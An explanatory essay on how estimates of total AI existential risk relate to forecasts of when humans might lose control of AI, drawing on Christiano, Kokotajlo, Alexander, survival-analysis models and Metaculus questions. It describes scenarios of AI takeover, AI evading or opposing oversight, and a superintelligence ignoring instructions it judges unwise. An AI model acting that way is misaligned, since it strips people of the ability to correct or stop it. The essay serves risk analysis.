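# How estimates of total AI existential risk relate to estimates of the time to loss of control

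## What do the two kinds of estimate measure?

Existential risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems cause human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Researchers and forecasters publish two kinds of estimate about it. Total risk, which most people call p(doom), is the probability that such a catastrophe ever happens, or happens before a distant date such as 2100. Estimates of time predict how soon an event will happen. That event is often loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop AI systems that pursue aims of their own.

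A forecaster can consistently say that people could lose control of AI within three years and that an AI catastrophe is unlikely, partly because "could" fits a probability of 2% as well as one of 60%. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, recalls that Philip Tetlock, who studies forecasting, found many expert predictions too vague to check; a warning that a country may soon face a currency crisis is of little use without a definition of the crisis and a deadline. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, is more careful than a forecaster who says only "could". He calls it a realistic possibility, "although unlikely", that humanity loses control over the future during 2027.

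A forecaster can think, without contradiction, that people will probably lose control of AI within three years and that catastrophe is unlikely, because losing control and suffering a catastrophe are different events.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can do most human jobs or most knowledge work, though writers set different thresholds. In *My AI Opinions*, a June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten, the blogger Scott Alexander sets the threshold at AI intelligent enough for 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Superintelligence means AI much better than the best people at nearly every mental task. Alexander uses two levels of superintelligence. One is AI obviously smarter than the top human geniuses in 90% of fields. The other, "Bostromian" superintelligence, is named after the philosopher Nick Bostrom and could advance technology by a century in one year if it had laboratories and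 factories. The arrival date is when somebody first builds AI of a stated level.

Alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and a misaligned AI is one that pursues other aims. In an AI takeover, AI systems rather than people decide what happens on Earth. A takeover is not necessarily an existential catastrophe, and AI can lead to an existential catastrophe without a takeover, for instance if a terrorist group uses it to design a disease that nobody survives.

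### What a total-risk figure leaves open

A p(doom) figure on its own leaves unclear what counts as doom, by when it would happen, whether the estimate assumes AGI arrives, and whether it assumes anyone slows AI development.

Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives a typical list of risk estimates: 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety scientist; around 20% from Elon Musk; between 10% and 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive; and between 10% and 20% from Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern neural networks. The four probably weren't all estimating the same thing. Amodei's range is for a "catastrophic outcome", which need not kill everybody. A reader can't tell whether Musk and Hinton, whose numbers look close, have the same event or time period in mind.

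Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, was more specific in a tweet that Harford quotes, putting the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a risk by a date, meaning the probability that the catastrophe has happened by then. A person's risk by a date can't exceed their total risk for the same event, because the total includes the period before that date. Hubinger's total must therefore also be above 10%, but we can't tell from the tweet by how much.

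Forecasts that specify an event and a date can also contradict each other in a way that bare figures can't. Tetlock is part of the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project in which AI systems forecast losses of stated sizes, from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. According to Harford, the AI forecasters put the chance that AI kills roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. If AI kills everybody by the mid-2030s, it has also killed a billion people by 2050, so anyone who gives the smaller event less than 5% cannot consistently give the larger one more than 10%. Hubinger and the AI forecasters therefore disagree, but it is impossible to say whether Musk and Hinton do.

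The question of what counts as doom matters more than it may seem. Paul Christiano (2023), in *My views on “doom”*, complained that people kept asking him for the probability of "a really bad outcome from AI" when that question has many versions. Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, separated dying from having a bad future. AI systems might take over and not kill everyone, and he thought there was a good chance of bad futures of this sort. He then gave a number for each version, with a warning that these were best guesses and not the output of any calibrated model. *Graphical Representations of Paul Christiano's Doom Model*, a forum post that turns his numbers into charts, has the full breakdown:

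| Outcome | Christiano's 2023 estimate | Components |
|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | 22% | 15% from AI systems that humans build; 7% from smarter systems that those AIs build later |
| Most humans die within ten years of powerful AI | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism |
| Humanity irreversibly messes up its future within ten years of powerful AI | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% extinction without a takeover; 15% in some other way, such as a permanent dystopia |

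Christiano could honestly have given his p(doom) as 20%, 22% or 46% on the day he wrote the post. The 22% is his probability of an AI takeover, and about half of it, 11 points, goes to worlds in which the takeover kills most people within the ten years. In the rest, most people survive the takeover at least that long. Describing the 22% as "the chance that AI kills us all" therefore roughly doubles his estimate of mass death from a takeover. The 20% is not "the risk of AI takeover" either, because it includes deaths in wars that no AI started.

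The ten-year clock in two of the rows is easy to misread as a forecast about the near future. It starts when somebody builds AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete, and the table has no date for that. The estimates would look the same whether Christiano expected such AI in 2027 or 2070. (The 46% does contain a hint about timing after arrival. It includes the whole 22% for takeover, and so the sum works only if nearly all the takeover risk falls inside the ten years.)

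Estimates of p(doom) also depend on which deaths a forecaster attributes to AI. Christiano distinguished between dying now and dying later, because people might survive the arrival of powerful AI and then die in some other disaster that faster technological change brings soon afterwards. He would not call such deaths "from AI", but he doubted that the distinction would comfort most people. Another forecaster with the same beliefs about the world could count them as deaths from AI and report a higher p(doom).

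Even "irreversibly" is a judgement call. One reply to the charts describes a hypothetical future in which AI keeps a single immortal dictator in power for a thousand years, after which humanity gets another try. That future would be bad but not permanent, so by a strict reading of the definition it isn't an existential catastrophe, and an estimate of total risk would not include it.

Estimates also depend on their conditions. Risk given arrival is the probability of catastrophe if powerful AI arrives in a stated period. A person who doubts that anyone will build AGI this century can estimate a high risk given arrival but a low total risk up to 2100, and an interviewer who doesn't ask which is which may print either. Leaving out the no-slowdown condition, the assumption that nobody deliberately slows AI development, causes similar confusion. In lectures published in *One of AI’s most careful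 thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Christiano's more recent statement that takeover would be "something like a coin flip" is about a world that builds AI as fast and as easily as it can.

Alexander's estimates in a single post assume different conditions. His arrival dates assume no international pause on AI research, while his p(doom), which he rounds to 20%, allows for one. The possibility of a pause barely changes his p(doom), partly because he expects a pause mostly to postpone the danger, perhaps for centuries, and "p(doom) calculations don't give points for delay". He is right about the calculation, though this is a peculiar feature of total risk, since a century's delay would matter enormously to everyone now alive but would not lower a total with no end date.

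### What a timeline dates

One might expect estimates of time to be cleaner, since they at least come with years on them. They have the same trouble in another place. In November 2026, when several well-known forecasters had just moved their dates closer, Mowshowitz complained that different people were talking about different things and listed six events that a "timeline" may refer to:

1. the development of an AI system with particular capabilities;
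2. some effect on the physical world;
3. the point of no return, after which human decisions can no longer change, for practical purposes, how things play out;
4. AI doing AI research and development, with humans functionally out of the loop;
5. visible takeover, with AI systems clearly in charge;
6. the death of every human being.

The list is not in chronological order. For example, automated AI research would most likely come before the point of no return, because many forecasters expect it to speed up everything else through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then do the same. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, therefore tracks a Superhuman AI Researcher, which could take over AI research, separately from a Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which could automate all white-collar work. Mowshowitz expects the Top-Expert-Dominating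 AI to follow quickly once the Superhuman AI Researcher exists.

Most published timelines estimate when AI will reach some level of capability. According to Mowshowitz, people now typically measure the time until some form of superintelligence. When a newspaper reports that an expert's timeline is three years, the expert has usually predicted what AI will be able to do by then, but readers may take this as a date for the end of the world. Several things have to happen in between. Alexander, for example, defines a "diffusion gap" as the time from AI that could do 90% of knowledge-work jobs to AI that does half of them. He lists release, regulation, and the training of AI for particular workplaces among the things that could lengthen it. He treats the gap between AGI and the point of no return as a separate quantity, which might be a few years or decades.

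An estimated arrival date can also depend on hidden conditions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that when Christiano gave a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year, he meant the chance if developers do not slow down.

Conditional timing, the date when a catastrophe would happen if it happens at all, is another quantity that people treat as a timeline. An example is "If AI destroys us, it will be in the 2030s." This sounds frightening, but it has no bearing on how likely the catastrophe is, so someone who thinks the total risk is 1% can say it with complete confidence.

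### The point of no return

Of the six dates, the point of no return is especially important to anyone who wants to prevent a catastrophe. Daniel Kokotajlo, in *The date of AI Takeover*, argued in 2020 that this is the date to forecast, and defined it as the day when the people working to reduce AI risk lose the ability to reduce it significantly. He had career planning in mind, since a plan that takes fifteen years to produce benefits is a bad one if AI takeover is near. He argued that it may be too late years before AI systems are firmly in political control and giving humans orders, which is how people who reason this way tend to picture takeover. It may also be too late before other milestones that forecasters favor, such as the world economy doubling in four years.

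Kokotajlo gave three examples. In one, a company has built a superhuman AGI and still keeps it confined. Nobody knows how to align it, other developers will soon have their own, and there isn't enough time to persuade them of the danger. They will release theirs, and the only way to oppose an unaligned AGI will be with another unaligned AGI. AGI might take years to conquer the world, but in Kokotajlo's view it is already too late to prevent that.

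In another example, no system is superhuman, but many weak and narrow AIs have spread through the economy and are starting to speed up growth. Their capabilities improve much faster than safety techniques, and they make so much money that political opposition blocks any attempt to slow them down or keep them out of positions of power. People wish they had done the safety research, or built a political movement, when the opposition was weaker.

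The oddest of the three scenarios, and maybe the most useful for separating the concepts, concerns persuasion. In it, AI is not very capable except at persuading people. Public debate has become so tribal that no government or AI project will take the risk seriously, because powerful factions with more money and data own the better persuasion tools. No AI in this scenario could overpower even a village, but the point of no return has passed because it depends on what people can still do as well as on what AI can do.

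Kokotajlo cited the philosopher Toby Ord, who had made the same argument about existential risks in general. When effects come after a long delay, as with climate change, Ord would date the risk by the last time anyone can act rather than by when the disaster arrives.

Loss of control may not happen on a single day, as Kokotajlo himself acknowledged at the end of the essay. He wrote that influence over the future might fade over several years, and that the fading might have started already. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) go much further in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*. They define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, and they argue that it comes in degrees and is always relative to somebody. One group can control a situation in which another has lost control, and people can lose control of small matters while keeping control of large ones. On this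 definition, AI far below superintelligence can cause people to lose some control, and such scenarios have existed for a long time. A forecast of "the time to loss of control" would then be a forecast of something that has already happened to many people in many small ways.

A related difficulty is that the point of no return depends on who is acting and what they can do. Kokotajlo's "we" refers to people trying to reduce AI risk, mainly through research and argument. A president who can order data centres to shut down might still be able to act some time after those people have run out of options.

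Mowshowitz concedes that people will probably lose the ability to change course gradually, with no single decisive moment, but keeps the concept of a point of no return. That seems right, provided forecasters define what they are dating. Economists can date recessions, even though output falls gradually, because they have agreed on what to count. AI forecasters have no such agreement. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) contrasts the older picture of loss of control as a threshold, where a capable system either is or isn't under human control, with newer schemes that grade it, including one from the Institute for Security and Technology with warning levels from 0 to 5. Forecasters who date the point of no return therefore need to specify whose control would be lost, over what, and how much of it. Otherwise, two people who both say "2029" may be predicting events of very different severity.

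### Being able to take over and taking over

Alexander uses the phrase "point of no return" for a different event than Kokotajlo does. He means the point where, "if an AI wanted to eliminate humanity", people would no longer have a plausible chance of stopping it. This could happen in either of two ways. AI might become able to eliminate humanity immediately, or it might run so much of government and the economy that people can no longer coordinate to leave a path that would eventually give it that ability. Alexander also requires that the AI be able to survive without humans, so it must have a plan for generating power and running data centres after they are gone.

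Alexander's point of no return is when an AI could eliminate humanity if it wanted to. He gives a separate probability that any AI will want to. People can therefore pass this point and never notice, because the AI that could have destroyed them didn't want to.

Either of the two points of no return can also come first. In Kokotajlo's persuasion story, people lose the ability to reduce the risk before any AI could beat them in a fight. Alexander's point could come first if an AI would win any conflict with humanity but still accepted correction from its developers. Kokotajlo's point would not have passed, because researchers could still lower the risk by improving the system's aims. People would also not have lost control in the sense of being unable to correct AI, although they would keep that control only because the AI cooperated.

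Official definitions of loss of control mostly concern whether people can stop AI, not what AI does with its freedom. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a scenario in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI models, as reproduced in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), describes humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. Neither definition specifies a number of deaths. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) states in a footnote that scenarios in which people can never regain control will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe, though they are likely to end in less than ideal futures that are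 locked in indefinitely.

Some definitions include harm. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), which found no consensus on a definition, quotes a statement by experts who met in Shanghai in 2025, which requires that the uncontrolled systems pose "catastrophic and existential risks". The *Playbook* grades scenarios by how severe they are and how hard it is to interrupt the consequences. The mildest degree is called deviation. Bounded loss of control is severe, but people can end it, and strict loss of control is severe and persistent. A forecaster who gives a date for strict loss of control is therefore also forecasting serious harm, unlike one who uses the European wording.

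### Three test cases

If a superintelligence wanted people to flourish, but nobody could stop it if it wanted something else, Alexander's point of no return would have passed. If it also ignored instructions it thought unwise, people would have lost control under the European definition too. Whether AI would have taken over depends on the definition of takeover. In 2023 Christiano defined it as rule by AI systems when people had failed to build systems that share their values or care a lot about helping them, which excludes this case. In the 2026 lectures he described it as a situation in which AI systems pursue goals and control what happens on Earth as humans do today, and in which anyone who wanted to stop them, including the American president, would be as ineffective as a private citizen against the US military. Taken literally, that includes the kind superintelligence, at least if it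 does control what happens. In Christiano and Wiblin, he describes takeover as the end of human sovereignty and self-determination, even if nobody dies.

Whether to count this case in total risk depends on values, and more evidence about AI will not settle it. On Chin and colleagues' account, people can keep control of what they care about without directly controlling AI systems. The subjects of a benevolent superintelligence might reliably get what they aim for, but they would have no remedy if it stopped being benevolent. Someone who regards that dependence as a drastic loss of humanity's prospects will report a high p(doom), while someone who expects the same future but would be content with it will report a low one.

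A slow handover of institutions to AI is also hard to fit into the definitions. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) distinguishes active loss of control, in which AI systems get around or oppose human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people delegate important decisions because of competitive pressure or trust in the AI. For example, a finance ministry might let AI draft its budget until, after some years, it no longer employs anyone who could draft one, and the same might happen in the banks, the courts and the army. Chin and colleagues summarise work by Kulveit and others, which describes economies, cultures and states drifting away from human preferences in this way until people can no longer meaningfully command resources or influence outcomes.

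The handover can happen without any AI wanting power. Somebody can still switch off any single model, so testing models one at a time reveals no problem, but nobody can switch off all of them and keep the food deliveries running. The second route in Alexander's definition does cover the later stages. But control isn't lost on any particular day, and a forecaster who watches for an AI's attempt to seize power could go on reporting that control is intact. If the drift is permanent and bad enough, it is an existential catastrophe to which a forecaster can assign a fairly definite probability but no date.

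By contrast, a takeover that leaves people alive may have a clear date, but whether it counts as a catastrophe depends on the definition. In this scenario, AI systems defeat or outmanoeuvre every government but leave most people to get on with their lives, out of either mild concern for humans or indifference. Christiano wrote that such an outcome may not even be an objectively terrible future, though he thought it "pretty bad" in expectation because humanity would have given up control over its destiny. Most definitions of existential catastrophe include it because the loss is permanent. Forecasts of deaths do not. If AI takes over the world and nobody dies, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook's question about a billion deaths resolves "no" that year. A forecaster who expects this outcome can truthfully say that AI will probably not kill many people, but can call catastrophe unlikely only if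 they define catastrophe as death.

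## How can total risk be low if control could be lost soon?

Total risk and timing combine by multiplication. Let R be total risk, the probability that an AI catastrophe ever happens. Let G(t) be conditional timing, the probability that the catastrophe has happened by date t, supposing that it happens at all. The risk by date t, F(t), is then:

F(t) = R × G(t)

If R is 20%, a catastrophe comes in 200 of 1,000 equally likely futures, and G(t) is the share of those 200 in which it has come by date t. As t increases, G(t) rises towards 100%, and F(t) rises with it but levels off at 20%. G(t) doesn't depend on the other 800 futures, so forecasters can change their minds about when a catastrophe would come without changing their minds about whether it will.

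Suppose that Anna's total risk is 20% and that she expects a catastrophe to come early if it comes. She puts a quarter of that risk within one year, half within three years and three quarters within six, so her risk by those dates is 5%, 10% and 15%, and it never exceeds 20%. Ben's total risk is 60%, but his conditional median is 30 years, so he puts half of that risk more than 30 years away. To fill in Ben's other years, the table assumes that the share of his 60% still to come halves every 30 years.

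| Time from now | Anna's risk by then | Ben's risk by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 5% | 1.4% |
| 3 years | 10% | 4% |
| 6 years | 15% | 8% |
| 30 years | between 15% and 20% | 30% |
| Ever | 20% | 60% |

Ben thinks catastrophe is three times as likely as Anna does, but her estimate of the risk over the next three years is two and a half times his. Which of them seems more alarmed depends on whether an interviewer asks for their p(doom) or about the next three years.

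Ben's 60% and 30 years don't by themselves imply a low three-year risk, because a median fixes only one point on the curve. He could put 40% of his conditional probability in the next three years and another 10% in the 27 years after that. His conditional median would still be 30 years, but his three-year risk would be 24%. Readers who want a forecaster's view of the near future therefore need a second point, such as the share of the risk that falls within three years.

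The risk from losing control of AI depends on both how likely the loss is and how likely it is to lead to catastrophe. For example, someone might think that people have a 60% chance of losing control within three years, and that such a loss would have a 25% chance of ending in catastrophe. Loss of control in that period then contributes 15 percentage points to total risk. Total risk can therefore be low even if control will probably be lost soon, provided that most losses of control are reversible or harmless and that later losses and other routes to catastrophe add little.

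In these symbols, the rule that risk by a date can't exceed total risk is:

R ≥ F(t), for every t

A person's estimate of total risk should be at least as high as their estimate of the three-year risk, but it can be much higher. For example, they can put total risk at 90% and the three-year risk near zero. The minimum applies only if both estimates assume the same conditions, because a three-year risk that assumes no slowdown may exceed a total that allows for one.

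### The median date that may not exist

The median date of an event is the date by which its probability reaches 50%. Anna's risk never gets past 20%, so she has no median date of catastrophe, and neither does anyone else whose total risk is below 50%. Her conditional median, which assumes that a catastrophe happens, is three years. If she tells an interviewer that her median is three years, most listeners will conclude that she gives a catastrophe within three years a 50% chance, when she gives it 10%.

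Ben has both kinds of median. His conditional median is 30 years, but his total risk doesn't reach 50% until five sixths of his conditional probability has accumulated, which takes about 78 years on the table's assumption. He can truthfully give either number, depending on how he interprets the question.

Using the average date does not solve this problem. The catastrophe never happens in Anna's 800 safe futures, so it has no date there unless we treat the date as infinitely far off. That makes the average infinite too, and it would be infinite even if only one future in a thousand were safe. Forecasters with a low total risk do better to give the dates by which their risk reaches some smaller percentage. Anna's risk reaches 5% in one year and 10% in three, and anyone whose total risk is above 10% can give a date for 10%.

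### Why a yearly risk need not add up to certainty

A natural objection to Anna's view is that the danger will persist year after year, so her risk should keep growing past 20%. Whether it does depends on the hazard rate, which is the chance that an event happens in the next short period if it hasn't happened yet. The term comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies how long things last before they fail. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) explains that the simplest model in this field is a constant hazard rate, which makes the chance of survival decline exponentially.

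With a constant risk of p per year, the chance of a catastrophe within n years is 1 − (1 − p)^n. At 5% a year, which is Anna's risk for the first year, this chance passes 50% in the fourteenth year, reaches 92% after fifty years and exceeds 99% after a century. A smaller constant risk takes longer to reach the same levels. *Survival Strategies* (Eubanks, 2008), whose examples range from hard drives to civilisations, points out that any constant yearly risk above zero makes the probability of surviving forever zero.

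Anna's hazard must therefore fall. She starts with a 5% risk for the first year. Over the next two years she assigns 5 of the remaining 95 percentage points, or about 2.7% a year, and over the three years after that she assigns 5 of the remaining 90, or about 1.9% a year. That leaves 5 points for all the time after year six. Eubanks summarizes a pattern like this as "years at risk", the number of years at the first year's rate that would give the same total risk. Anna's figure is about 4.4 years, though she spreads the risk over a longer period.

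A falling hazard keeps the total risk from approaching 100% only if it falls quickly enough. Suppose the hazard is 5% in the first year, 2.5% in the second and 1.7% in the third, falling in proportion to the number of the year. The total still approaches 100%, because the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit. If the hazard instead falls with the square of the year, to about 1.3% in the second year and 0.6% in the third, the total levels off at about 8%, according to one of Eubanks's formulas. But even with the slower decline, the total is only about 22% after 75 years and takes more than 400,000 years to pass 50%. The long-run total therefore matters mainly for p(doom) estimates with no end date, rather than those that stop at 2100.

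*Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) puts the same condition in continuous time. Cumulative risk, X, is the area under the curve of the hazard rate over time. The probability of long-run survival is e^(−X), so survival is possible only if X is finite. Anyone who thinks the hazard rate is high today and still hopes for a long future has to believe that we live in a temporary "time of perils", an idea the paper traces to Carl Sagan.

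The philosopher David Thorstad has complained that people mostly assert the time of perils without much defence, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner offer an economic argument for it. As societies grow richer, they value extra consumption less and their future more, so they are willing to give up more consumption for safety. In their model, the hazard rises while dangerous technologies arrive, then falls as people spend more to control them, provided that people value safety strongly enough as they get richer. The result describes what a sensible planner would do, so it offers little reassurance to anyone who expects governments to handle AI badly.

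For AI, I put more weight on another distinction in their paper, between risk from the state of technology and risk from the transition to a new technology.

 

Nuclear arsenals are a risk of the first kind, because they can destroy us in any year that they exist. Building the first superintelligence may be a risk of the second kind. If it is aligned and can keep misaligned rivals from appearing, the danger is largely over, and we should expect the hazard to collapse after a few years. But if every later year brings another developer who could build a misaligned superintelligence, the hazard persists until somebody finds a way to stop them. Anna's 20% makes sense if the hazard collapses, but needs much more explanation if it persists.

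Many published comparisons assume a constant hazard but barely mention it. Globaia's *How It Could Go*, an online set of charts, converts forecasts of AI extinction by 2100 into yearly rates by assuming the same risk in each of 75 years. The 3% that AI experts gave in a 2022 forecasting tournament becomes about 1 in 2,500 a year, four times the risk that Globaia cites as the limit for an existing dam. This is a fair average, but it doesn't show whether the risk is concentrated in certain years. An expert who puts half of that 3% in a single five-year period is estimating a risk of about 1 in 330 for each of those years. Globaia rightly declines to convert a 10% figure from a survey of AI researchers, because the survey set no date.

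### What happens instead of a catastrophe

Medical statisticians have a model with the same form as F(t) = R × G(t). In a "mixture cure model", some patients will never have the event under study, such as the return of a cancer, and the model sets their event time to infinity. Putter and Andersen (2026), in *No cure for cure models*, write the probability of having avoided the event up to time t as:

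S(t) = π + (1 − π) × S_u(t)

Here π is the share of patients who are immune, and S_u(t) is the probability that a patient who isn't immune has not had the event by time t. Subtracting both sides from 1 gives the formula for AI risk, with 1 − π as total risk and 1 − S_u(t) as conditional timing.

Putter and Andersen describe the model mainly to warn against using it. The immune share appears as a plateau at the end of a survival curve, where the data are thinnest. They simulated 5,000 cases with a hazard that rises and falls in waves and sometimes drops close to zero. Everyone would eventually have had the event, so the true immune share was zero. When they stopped following the cases during a lull, standard tests found a plateau, and the model's estimate of the immune share was about 55%. When they continued until the next lull, the estimate was about 25%.

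Forecasters of AI catastrophe have even less evidence, since they can observe only one world and its outcome isn't known yet. A few years without a catastrophe can't show where cumulative risk levels off, although they may be a reason to revise an estimate. Someone who claims that total risk levels off at 20% needs to explain why it would stop rising.

Putter and Andersen prefer to ask what happens to the patients who don't relapse. Usually they die of something else, which statisticians call a competing risk because it prevents the event under study. In data on 1,406 leukaemia patients who had bone marrow transplants, patients over 30 were much more likely to die in remission, before they could relapse. Under the cure model, they instead appeared slightly more likely to be cured of relapse.

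Several outcomes could compete with an AI catastrophe in this way. Researchers might solve alignment permanently, or governments might enforce a lasting ban on dangerous systems. A nuclear war or a pandemic might also end civilisation first, which would lower the risk from AI only because another catastrophe had happened instead. So we should ask Anna what she thinks happens in her 800 other futures.

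A simple version of the mathematics shows how competing outcomes can hold total risk down even if the yearly danger never falls. Let a be the hazard rate of an AI catastrophe and b the hazard rate of a permanent solution, both constant, so that whichever comes first settles the matter. By a formula in Koller, Raatz and colleagues (2011), in *Competing risks and the clinical community*, the risk by time t is:

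F(t) = [a / (a + b)] × [1 − e^(−(a + b)t)]

The left-hand bracket is R and the right-hand bracket is G(t). With a at 5% a year and b at 20% a year, total risk is 5/25, or 20%. The cumulative risk is about 4% after one year, 11% after three and 16% after six, close to Anna's figures. The yearly risk stays the same while the question remains open, but her total is low because the question probably won't remain open for long.

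In this model, the ratio of the two rates determines total risk and their sum determines timing. Halving both rates leaves total risk at 20% and doubles the conditional median from about 2.8 years to 5.5. Doubling only the rate of solutions cuts total risk to 11%, but it also shortens the conditional median to about 1.5 years, because a catastrophe now has to happen sooner to come before a solution. A forecaster who becomes more hopeful about safety research could therefore report a shorter conditional timeline than before, which a reader could mistake for growing alarm.

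Leaving out the competing outcome can produce a large error. A hazard of 5% a year gives a ten-year risk of 39% on its own, but 18% alongside the 20% annual rate of solutions. This mistake is common in clinical research. Koller and colleagues reviewed 50 clinical studies from leading journals in which patients were susceptible to competing risks, and found problems with how 35 of the studies handled those risks.

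They also give a hypothetical trial in which a drug halves the hazard of death from one disease and has no effect on other causes. Deaths from other causes still go up, because more patients live long enough to die of them. Similarly, preventing a nuclear war could slightly raise the total risk from AI, because the world would be more likely to survive long enough to build dangerous AI. A rise in p(doom) from one cause may therefore be a side effect of the world becoming safer overall.

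### Two Metaculus questions

Forecasts on Metaculus, a website where volunteers estimate the probability and timing of future events, show low total risk alongside a fairly early conditional date. In late 2025, 76 forecasters gave a 2% chance of a yes to *Before 2100, will AI cause the human population to fall below 5000 individuals?* (lbiii, 2024). By then, 71 forecasters had also answered Metaculus' *If humanity goes extinct due to an AI catastrophe before 2300* (2022). Their median date for the last human's death in that case was February 2046, and the median was later July 2046.

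The forecasters do not expect AI to wipe out humanity by 2046, even though the median date in the conditional forecast is February 2046. The middle half of that forecast ran from May 2033 to 2086, so at least three quarters of the conditional probability fell before 2100. If one treats the two questions as being about the same event, a 2% risk by 2100 implies a total risk between 2% and 2.7% by 2300. The risk before February 2046 is then half of that total, or between 1% and 1.3%, and the risk before May 2033 is between 0.5% and 0.7%.

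However, the questions have different deadlines and describe slightly different events. One requires only that fewer than 5,000 people remain, while the other requires that nobody does. A scenario in which a few thousand people survived in bunkers would count towards the 2% even if their descendants repopulated the Earth.

The 5,000-person threshold comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies methods of prediction. The institute's *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) uses it to stand for extinction and requires AI to be a direct or proximate cause of the deaths. This means the deaths must have been extremely unlikely without substantial involvement of AI within the year before the event. A slow decline that began with people handing their institutions to AI decades earlier might not qualify.

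Neither question is about when humans would lose control. If AI took over in 2035 and the last human died in 2046, only 2046 would count for the conditional question, and a takeover that left most people alive would not count for either. Even among Metaculus' own questions, the date depends on the event. The conditional median for an AI catastrophe this century, which need not kill everybody, was April 2036, ten years before the median for the last death.

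None of these figures deserves too much weight, because different people answer each question and nobody makes them reconcile their answers. Metaculus forecasters gave only a 1% chance on *Will humans go extinct before 2100?* (jzima, 2017), which covers every cause of extinction, compared with the 2% for near-extinction from AI alone. Those two figures are compatible if half of the near-extinctions leave survivors who last until 2100. The 1% is harder to reconcile with the 2% on *Five years after AGI, will humans be extinct?* (will_aldred, 2024). Taken at face value, they are consistent only if AGI has at most a 50% chance of arriving by the mid-2090s, though rounding may explain part of the gap.

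*Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, found a wider gap for an earlier date, between a 0.3% chance of extinction by 2100 and a 12% chance, implied by a series of questions, of losing more than 95% of the population. These are different events, but that would explain a fortyfold difference only if the survivors were very likely to avoid extinction.

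Forecasters who are scored on accuracy also have an incentive to understate extinction risk. *Some global catastrophic risk estimates* quotes a half-joking recommendation to give extinction the lowest available probability, because forecasters would not be alive to lose points if they were wrong.

A single community figure can also hide wide disagreement among forecasters. When only 44 people had answered the 5,000-person question, Metaculus showed a median of 1% and a mean of 19.1%, so the more worried half must have averaged at least 37%. If the less worried half also answered the conditional question, most of them would have been giving a date for an outcome they thought very unlikely, and they could still have named 2046 as readily as anyone else.

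## Why do some people who expect powerful AI soon think it will probably go well?

Scott Alexander gives AGI a 25% chance of arriving by 2027, and his p(doom) is 20%. His June 2026 post on Astral Codex Ten is a good place to see how someone can hold both views, because he puts a number on each step between AGI and disaster and argues against himself at every step. These are his estimates of timing:

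| | 25% chance | 50% chance | 75% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI arrives by | 2027 | 2034 | 2045 |
| Gap from AGI to AI smarter than the top geniuses in 90% of fields | under 1 year | under 4 years | under 10 years |
| Gap from AGI to AI doing half of knowledge-work jobs | under 3 years | under 10 years | no figure |
| Gap from AGI to "Bostromian" superintelligence | under 2 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |
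| Gap from AGI to the point of no return | under 3 years | under 10 years | under 50 years |

Alexander calls the last row a "hand-wavey attempt to multiply some of the others". In his most likely scenario, AGI arrives in 2031 and the point of no return comes in the late 2030s or early 2040s.

Part of the answer is that Alexander expects AGI soon but doesn't expect people to lose the ability to stop it soon. On the fastest path in his table, the point of no return would pass by the end of 2030 only if AGI arrived by 2027 and the gap between the two was under three years. Each has a 25% chance, so the chance of both is about 6% if they are independent and 25% if they always occur together. They may well be linked, since AI that improves itself quickly would shorten both periods.

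He estimates a 20% chance that the first AIs past the point of no return will want to eliminate humanity. By definition, nobody could plausibly stop them, so this is nearly an estimate of the chance of extinction. The 20% figure assumes that companies keep working on safety about as hard as they do now. If they made only the effort that normal commercial incentives encourage, his estimate would be 50%.

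Alexander's optimism therefore depends partly on how he expects companies to behave. Ryan Greenblatt, a safety researcher who is generally more worried, also thinks effort matters a great deal. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports his view that political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

The 20% leaves out much of what most definitions count as an existential catastrophe. If the first AIs past the point of no return spare humanity, Alexander sees a further 30% chance that something else permanently curtails its potential. The AIs might be partly misaligned, or they might serve a regime with abhorrent values. He doesn't combine the two figures. Read as conditional, the 30% applies only to the 80% of futures in which AI doesn't want to eliminate people, and the total is:

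0.20 + 0.80 × 0.30 = 0.44

This 44% is a calculation from Alexander's numbers, not an estimate he has published. It is rough because his 30% includes nuclear war or an engineered plague on the way to superintelligence, and some of those disasters would happen before any AI passed the point of no return. But it is consistent with his forecast of a 40% chance that the world of 2100 looks like utopia to the people living in it. Together, the two figures leave about 16% for futures that are neither utopian nor catastrophic.

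Anyone who accepts all of these numbers can still say that AI will probably go well, but the odds are only slightly better than even. If safety effort is purely commercial, the same calculation gives a 65% chance that AI goes badly.

### Can AI solve alignment before it can overpower people?

Alexander chose 20% over 50% mainly because an AI that can solve the alignment problem might arrive before any AI that could take people past the point of no return, and solve the problem for them. He suggests that the dumbest AI able to do this may be no smarter than the best human researchers, because a company could run millions of copies of it to do the equivalent of centuries of work.

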